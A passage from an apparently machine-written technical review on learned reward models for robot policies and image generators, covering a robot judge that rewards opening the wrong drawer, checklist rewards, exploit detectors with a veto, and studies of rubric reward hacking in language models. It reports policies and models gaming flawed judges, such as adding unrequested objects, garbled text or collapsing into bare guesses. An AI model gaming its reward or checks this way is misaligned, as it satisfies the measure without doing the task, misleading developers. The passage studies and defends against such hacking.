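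Robometer's published training recipe does not avoid the drawer problem. It penalises the robot for every step and ends the attempt once the probability of success passes 0.6. In total, 89% of wrong-drawer failures passed this threshold, but only 73% of successes did. The failures also passed it earlier, after 236 steps on average compared with 295 for successes, so they incurred fewer penalties. The upper drawer started partly open, which may be why opening it was quicker. Thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7 gave similar results.

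### Why accuracy on recordings did not predict this

Robometer had looked accurate before training. Given a random success and a random failure from the initial policy's attempts, it scored the success higher 85% of the time (an AUROC of 0.85). Guessing would give 50%.

The figure is an average over two kinds of failure. Of the 424 failures, 72 involved the wrong drawer, or 17%. Robometer ranked successes above these only 54% of the time, and above the other failures, in which the robot had mostly achieved little, 91% of the time. The overall figure is

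0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 = 0.85.

The easy failures therefore raised the overall figure and obscured poor performance on the difficult ones. With a different initial policy, which had already trained on rewards from both judges, Robometer ranked successes above failures 81% of the time across all recorded attempts, but above wrong-drawer failures only 37% of the time. Of the 16 attempts it scored highest, 13 had opened the wrong drawer.

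The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies each attempt's original probability by exp(r/β) for a score r, explains why such failures grow. When β is large, so that training changes the policy only slightly, the share of an outcome c becomes approximately

p(c) · (1 + (average score of c − average score of all attempts) / β).

An outcome therefore becomes more common if it scores above the policy's average, even if successes score higher. Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 across all attempts. With β at 1, successes would grow from 17% to about 23% of attempts, and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to about 18%. Both would replace attempts in which the robot did very little.

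Under strong optimisation, the outcomes with the very highest scores become the most common. If many of those are wrong-drawer failures, they also start to replace successes, as happened with the selectors.

A developer can therefore run a test before training. The initial policy makes a few hundred attempts, someone labels the outcomes, and the judge scores the attempts. If wrong-object failures score above the average, training will probably make them more common. In the stacking task, the relevant comparison is between wrong and correct stacks, because the initial policy chose a cube by its position, so a wrong stack mostly took the place of a correct one.

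The test's predictions were correct in all nine main experiments, and the researchers made seven of them before training. The test needs between 120 and 512 labelled attempts, while one training run uses 5,040. In the selector experiments with Robometer and the drawers, the gap between the wrong-drawer score and the average correlated at 0.80 with the later rise in wrong-drawer failures, while the AUROC between successes and wrong-drawer failures correlated at only 0.10. These correlations come from just five runs, so their exact values mean little.

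These results limit what one can conclude from the correlation of 0.83 that Lee and colleagues found. Higher accuracy helps when the gain comes from rejecting failures that the policy could otherwise exploit, but accuracy on attempts in which the robot hardly moved adds little protection, however much it raises the average. The test is also limited to outcomes that the initial policy already produces and that someone has thought to label.

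### Removing the reward for the wrong object

Luo and colleagues addressed the wrong-drawer failures by changing the images given to Robometer. After each simulated attempt, they put every object the instruction did not name back in its original place and rendered the frames again for Robometer to judge. If the robot had opened only the upper drawer, the new frames showed an arm moving in front of an unchanged cabinet. Training more gently would only have slowed the problem, since these failures increased at every stage as the policy moved away from its starting point.

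This lowered the average score of wrong-drawer failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new average for all attempts. Training on the new score raised simulated success to 31% and left wrong-drawer failures at 16%, the same as training on true completion. On the real robot, wrong-drawer failures fell to 11%, versus 24% for the ordinary Robometer policies, with about the same success rate. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had done the most harm, wrong stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%.

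Re-rendering the frames without resetting the objects did not help, so the gain came from the reset. A simpler rule, which withheld the reward whenever another object moved by more than 1 mm, failed on the drawers. In 85 of its 88 successes, the initial policy had moved another drawer at least that far.

The method requires no outcome labels, but it needs a simulator in which the developer can reset individual objects. It also applies only to errors about which object the robot moved. For example, the toy monkey held above the towel would look the same in the new frames, because the instruction names both objects.

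### Larger models since 2023

In 2023, two teams found that training with larger CLIP-style models produced better agents, and one team expected future models to overcome most remaining limitations. The benchmark by Lee and colleagues gives that view some support. Among the Qwen2.5-VL models, the average error fell from 1.61 at 3 billion parameters to 1.17 at 7 billion, 1.14 at 32 billion and 0.99 at 72 billion.

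The error of the newer Qwen3-VL models fell from 1.03 at 4 billion parameters to 0.89 at 8 billion, but the 30-billion-parameter model was no better, at 0.90. The latest model was not always the most accurate, either. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, had an error of 0.89, compared with 0.81 for GPT-5, from August.

Training data often mattered more than size. Fine-tuning Qwen3-VL 8B on graded robot videos reduced its error by 0.23, more than any increase in model size did within that family. SOLE-R1, with 8 billion parameters, trained robots on far more tasks than GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro did. Schroeder and colleagues found that the number of tasks robots could learn grew with the variety of tasks in SOLE-R1's training data.

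Specialised training was not sufficient either. RoboReward 8B had the lowest error of the 22 models, but policies trained with it opened the wrong drawer about as often as those trained with Robometer, a judge half its size. The judges in these comparisons had different training data, so the comparisons do not isolate the effect of size, which the 2023 experiments tried to do.

The judges in these studies also date from 2025 and early 2026, and stronger models may be better at identifying which drawer a robot has opened. A developer could use the same few hundred labelled attempts to check whether a stronger model still scores wrong-drawer failures above the policy's average.

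## Checklists and exploit detectors added to preference scores (2026)

A preference scorer reduces a picture to one number, so an attractive background can offset a missing object. In 2026, researchers tried to state the goal more explicitly, as written rules or questions that a VLM judge applies to each picture. The most complete version came in October from Arena, a company that runs a public leaderboard of AI models. Arena's version combines a preference scorer with two checklists and detectors for known exploits.

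### Rules learned from preference pairs

In *AutoRubric-T2I* (May 2026), Kao, Huo and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 500 steps with HPSv3 as the reward model. One prompt asked only for a conical chef hat hidden behind a spherical snowball. The trained generator added a person and missed details of the prompt, yet HPSv3 gave the picture a high score. This is a single example, but it fits HPSv3's known bias towards attractive faces.

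Their remedy replaces the scorer with about 20 written rules that apply to every prompt. For a prompt c and a picture x,

score = w₁ · P("Yes" | rule 1, c, x) + … + w_N · P("Yes" | rule N, c, x).

The VLM Qwen3-VL-8B supplies the probabilities. The rules and their weights come from only 256 pairs of pictures with human choices:

1. A stronger VLM, Gemini 3 Flash, receives a prompt, both pictures and the human choice. It explains the choice and turns the explanation into general rules.
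2. Qwen3-VL-8B scores every picture on every rule.
3. A regression finds the weights that best reproduce the human choices, and the procedure keeps the rules with the largest positive weights.
4. Gemini 3 Flash examines 16 pairs that the current rules rank wrongly and proposes new rules. The procedure then returns to step 2, for ten rounds in all.

The regression minimises

Σ −log σ(Σⱼ wⱼΔⱼ) + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|,

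where the first sum runs over the pairs and Δⱼ is the preferred picture's lead on rule j. The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss. The second adds a cost for every weight, so a rule that contributes little beyond the others gets a weight of zero and drops out.

On the text-to-image pairs of Multimodal RewardBench 2, Qwen3-VL-8B agreed with people 62.5% of the time with these rules and 59.4% when it compared the two pictures directly. HPSv3 also reached 59.4%. The rules raised Gemini 3 Flash's agreement by less than one point from 70.8%.

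The rules also worked better than HPSv3 as a training reward. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score on short prompts from TIIF, a test of prompt following, rose from 65.3% to 68.8% with HPSv3 and to 71.6% with the rules. On UniGenBench++, a similar test, HPSv3 lowered the score from 61.0% to 58.8%, while the rules raised it to 62.7%. Thirty annotators also chose the best of four pictures for each of 20 prompts. They picked the rule-trained model's picture 44.8% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance, although 20 prompts is a small sample.

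Developers can inspect written rules, unlike the weights of a neural network. In the set learned from HPSv3's data, a rule about sophisticated lighting and atmosphere has the largest weight, 1.52. Another rule, with a weight of 0.76, puts composition and atmosphere above literal accuracy, such as the number of objects, if the picture looks much better. A rule to include every requested object has a weight of 0.50, and one against omitting requested objects to make a scene more appealing has a weight of only 0.02. Rules chosen to reproduce human votes can therefore reproduce the biases in those votes, but a developer can find and delete such rules.

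### A checklist for each prompt

*RubricRL* (2025) uses a VLM to write yes-or-no questions for each prompt, because general rules do not name the objects that each prompt asks for. The reward is the share of positive answers.

*Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) adds dependencies between the checklist questions. If the prompt is for a colouring page with a pattern that includes tiny skulls, the questions are whether there are skulls, whether they are tiny and whether they belong to the pattern. If there are no skulls, the other two answers also count as no, so the picture can't earn points for some other tiny object. A generator trained without these dependencies won 45.8% of comparisons against one trained with them.

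Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on HPSv3 alone lowered its checklist score by about 14%. Training on the checklist alone raised that score by 8% but did not improve HPSv3 or PickScore scores.

Adding more preference scorers did not solve the problem. A generator trained on a weighted sum of four public scorers won only 38.2% of comparisons with the original generator. When a generator was trained on both the checklist and PickScore, human voters preferred it to the original in 55.9% of cases.

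### Pictures that satisfy a checklist too well

In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (October 2026), Ban, Hsu and colleagues at Arena applied the same combination to FLUX.2-dev, an open generator with 32 billion parameters. When one prompt asked for children's toys to appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a forgotten cup of tea, the trained generator also put a solid wooden horse on the table.

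A checklist of requested content encourages such additions. In a hypothetical 18-question checklist, one question is whether there is a toy horse, and two more depend on the answer. If the judge overlooks a faint horse in the steam, the picture loses all three points. A solid horse makes a yes to the first question almost certain, which also keeps the other two points from being lost automatically. No question covers whether the table should be empty.

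Language models show a similar effect. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) found that 90.2% of the weight in its checklists rewarded an answer for containing something. After a model was trained on medical questions, judges with the checklist preferred its answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the checklist, judges from the same three model families preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 but conciseness fell by 2.91.

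Ban, Hsu and colleagues respond with another checklist, this one for unwanted content. Its items include whether the background is plain when the prompt calls for a plain one, and whether the picture is free of prominent objects that nobody requested. When the researchers applied this checklist to every prompt, the generator overcorrected, also removing harmless background details and in one case leaving a flat white field.

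They therefore had a language model sort the prompts into three groups. "Strict" prompts, such as "top down pixel trader space ship with no background", leave little room for additions. "Open" ones, such as "cat in red moccasins", leave plenty of room, and "neutral" ones fall in between. The checklist for unwanted content counts only for strict prompts. With this restriction, the generator beat the original in 64.2% of comparisons, up from 60.5% without it. Two authors labelled 400 prompts and agreed with the classifier on whether a prompt was strict in 89.5% of cases.

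Only about 31% of the training prompts are strict. For the rest, neither checklist penalises added objects, so a generator can still include more than the prompt requests.

### Two exploits and a veto

The preference scorer in this recipe is the Arena scorer, which was trained from the VLM Qwen3.6-27B on about five million votes. During training, Ban, Hsu and colleagues randomly changed each picture's brightness, contrast and saturation by up to about 5% and added faint noise, to make the scorer less sensitive to these features. Changes this small would probably not remove a broad preference for vivid colour.

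The preference score and the two checklist scores have different scales. For each one, the method subtracts the average over the current batch and divides by the standard deviation. The reward for a picture is then

R = z_preference + z_requested + g · z_unwanted,

where g is 1 for strict prompts and 0 for all others.

The training method, DiffusionNFT, needs only the number R, not the scorer's gradient. It compares 24 pictures for the same prompt and converts each R into a weight r between 0 and 1. It then adds noise to each picture and minimises

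r · ‖v_new − v‖² + (1 − r) · ‖(2v_old − v_new) − v‖².

Here v is the true direction from the picture to the noise, and v_old and v_new are the old and new networks' predictions of it. The expression 2v_old − v_new is the new prediction reflected about the old one. A good picture has a large r and pulls the new prediction towards v, while a poor one pulls the reflected prediction towards v and so pushes the new prediction away from v.

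After this first stage of training, the researchers examined 205 failures and found two recurring exploits. The generator added unrequested, garbled writing to images, for example on a napkin. It also drifted towards photorealism when the prompt named another style, such as the storybook illustrations of Elsa Beskow.

The second stage trains a new generator with a detector for each exploit. To detect garbled writing, the VLM judge answers a question about the picture alone. To detect excessive photorealism, it compares the picture with one that the original generator made from the same prompt, because excessive realism is hard to judge from a single picture. It makes this comparison only when the prompt asks for a style other than photography.

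A detected exploit triggers a veto on the preference score:

z_safe = z − v · max(z, 0).

Here z is the normalised preference score, and v is 1 if a detector finds an exploit and 0 otherwise. If z is 1.2, a detected exploit reduces the score to 1.2 − 1.2 = 0. If z is −0.5, the maximum is 0, so the score remains −0.5. A picture with no detected exploit keeps its original score.

The veto is fairly mild. A score of 0 is the batch average, so a vetoed picture can still rank above a clean one that scores −0.5. The veto also has no effect when all of a prompt's pictures score below the batch average. Suppose the clean pictures score −0.8 and one with garbled writing scores −0.2. Neither score changes, so training still favours the garbled picture if the checklist scores are equal.

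### Win rates over the original generator

Gemini 3.5 Flash compared pictures from the trained and original versions of FLUX.2-dev for 1,000 prompts, judging each pair in both orders. A win rate of 0.5 means the two versions are equally good. GPT-5.4 repeated the comparisons as a check.

| Training reward | Arena scorer, Gemini | Arena scorer, GPT-5.4 | PickScore, Gemini | PickScore, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
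| Preference score only | 0.507 | 0.417 | 0.461 | 0.517 |
| Requested-content checklist only | 0.366 | 0.367 | 0.366 | 0.367 |
| Preference and requested content | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.577 | 0.537 |
| First stage: both checklists | 0.642 | 0.561 | 0.581 | 0.611 |
| Second stage: detectors added | 0.635 | 0.567 | 0.571 | 0.585 |
| Average of both stages' weights | 0.660 | 0.572 | 0.626 | 0.623 |

The checklist-only row shows the same run in all four columns because that run used no preference scorer. The 95% intervals are about ±0.025. Each figure comes from the best of five saved versions, chosen on the same prompts used to calculate the figure, so all the figures are probably slightly too high.

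The preference score and the checklist were much more useful together than separately. Training on the Arena scorer alone left the generator about as good as the original, as judged by Gemini, but the pictures followed the prompts less closely, and longer training made this worse. Training on the checklist alone produced pictures with washed-out detail.

Ban, Hsu and colleagues also tested how the amount of preference data affects the result. They repeated the first stage with versions of their scorer saved after different numbers of votes.

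| Votes used to train the scorer | Win rate (Gemini) |
|---|---|
| About 10,000 | 0.537 |
| About 100,000 | 0.607 |
| About 500,000 | 0.611 |
| About 5.6 million | 0.642 |

More votes helped, but most of the gain came with the first 100,000. The earliest version had also received only about ten updates of about 1,000 pairs each, so a scorer trained to completion on 10,000 votes might have done better. The benefit of a large data set also depends on the judge. PickScore learned from about 500,000 choices, yet with GPT-5.4 as judge, the first-stage generator trained with PickScore had a higher win rate (0.611) than the one trained with the Arena scorer (0.561).

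### Veto or addition

Hong and colleagues added their defect score to the other rewards. Ban, Hsu and colleagues compared this kind of addition with the veto, using the same detectors for both. With Gemini as judge, the veto scored 0.635 and addition 0.526 when the Arena scorer was used, and 0.571 and 0.419 when PickScore was used. The veto also did better with both scorers when GPT-5.4 was the judge. Addition also did worse than using no detectors.

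Their explanation is that an added reward becomes a new target, which a generator can raise by learning to pass the detectors. The scaling may also have contributed. If a detector flags 5% of the pictures and the method normalises its score like the others, a flagged picture and a clean one differ by 1/√(0.05 × 0.95), or about 4.6 standard deviations. One false alarm could then outweigh all of a picture's other scores, whereas a mistaken veto removes only the positive part of the preference score.

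The comparison used only one weight for the added detector score, so a smaller weight might have worked better. Research on language models gives some reason to doubt that lowering the weight would work reliably. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) studied a main reward for correct answers and a side reward for short ones. Under an equal-weight sum, a bare guess that always earns the brevity point has a higher expected reward than careful reasoning that earns the correctness point only 60% of the time. A smaller weight on brevity delayed the collapse into guessing but did not prevent it, and a weight that was safe for one model size failed for another.

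Their remedy gives the brevity point only to correct answers. With Qwen3-4B, the chance of at least one correct answer in four attempts was 58.1% under this rule and 22.0% when the brevity point was added regardless of correctness. Under the veto on detected exploits, too, passing an easy check earns nothing by itself.

*WeLM-Image* (2026), a technical report on a newer image model, uses multiplication for a similar purpose. Its reward for editing a picture is

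r = P · (0.4 + 0.4C + 0.2Q),

where P measures whether the edit follows the instruction, C whether the rest of the picture stays consistent, and Q the visual quality, all between 0 and 1. A flawless picture that mostly ignores the instruction, with P = 0.2, gets 0.2. One that follows it fully, with C and Q at only 0.5, gets 0.7.

### How much the detectors contributed

The detectors work better as a veto than as an addition to the score, but they did not raise the overall win rate. It was 0.642 before the detectors and 0.635 after, a difference well within the margin of error. On 791 prompts from an outside benchmark, the win rate was 0.563 both before and after.

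The detectors may still have changed the kinds of mistakes the generator makes. Clean lettering was the main reason for 9% of its wins in the second stage, compared with 3% in the first. However, Ban, Hsu and colleagues do not report how often garbled writing or unwanted photorealism occurred before and after they added the detectors, so it is unclear how much either exploit declined.

The detectors also cover only exploits that someone has already found. The question about writing covers garbled, misspelled or needlessly repeated text, so it would probably catch "sixx" in the 2023 turtle pictures but not a correctly spelled "six". A generator trained under the veto could develop new exploits, which would require another audit. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to automate such audits for language models, with a testbed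 that plants known biases in the judge and a system that searches training outputs for signs of hacking.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026), also about language models, leaves out a random part of the checklist at each training step to make unknown exploits harder to learn. If the score is an equally weighted average of the checklist answers, this would not change a picture's expected score, so an added wooden horse would still raise the score on average. Dropout in an aesthetic scorer probably failed for the same reason.

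Another weakness is the heavy reliance on VLMs. Qwen3.6-27B answers the checklist and detector questions during training, and the preference scorer starts from the same model, so they may share errors. Gemini models wrote the checklists, sorted the prompts and judged the results. With the Arena scorer, the gains were smaller when GPT-5.4, a partly independent check, judged them. On another generator, Ideogram 4, the two judges disagreed about the version trained on the Arena scorer and requested content. Its win rate was 0.401 with Gemini and 0.579 with GPT-5.4.

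A stronger judge would help but might not be enough. Mahmoud and colleagues measured what share of the checklist points a language model newly earned during training were rejected by all three strong outside judges. On medical questions, that share rose from 39% to 65% with a weak training judge and stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong one.

All the results for FLUX.2-dev also come from one random seed. The published intervals reflect the choice of test prompts but not the variation between training runs, so differences of one or two points could disappear if the training were repeated.

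### Averaged weights and human votes

The final generator averages the trained add-ons from the two stages:

Δθ = ½Δθ₁ + ½Δθ₂.

Ban, Hsu and colleagues averaged the first-stage and second-stage generators because the two failed on different prompts. The first-stage generator clearly lost to the original on 204 prompts and the second-stage one on 234, but only 92 prompts were common to both. Averaging raised the win rate from 0.642 to 0.660 with the Arena scorer, where the intervals overlap, and from 0.581 to 0.626 with PickScore. Averaging two saved versions from the second stage gave only 0.644 with the Arena scorer and 0.561 with PickScore.

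Part of the gain may simply come from changing the weights less. If the two add-ons change the weights in different directions, their average is a smaller change than either one, and Clark and colleagues had found that scaling down a single add-on reduces overfitting to the scorer. Running the first-stage generator with its add-on scaled down would test this.

The best evidence for the whole recipe comes from people. On Arena's public leaderboard, users compare pictures without knowing which generator made them. FLUX.2-dev had a score of about 1133 before training, 1190 after the first stage and 1202 with the averaged weights, with margins of 13 to 14 points on the first and last figures. On the usual Elo scale, the probability of winning a comparison with a lead of d points is

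1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

The total rise of 69 points corresponds to beating the original generator in about 60% of comparisons. About 57 points came from the first stage, before the detectors were added. The researchers did not enter the second-stage generator separately, so the votes do not show how much the detectors contributed. The preference scorer was also trained on earlier votes from the same leaderboard, so the result is good evidence that the method suits these voters but weaker evidence that it suits other people.
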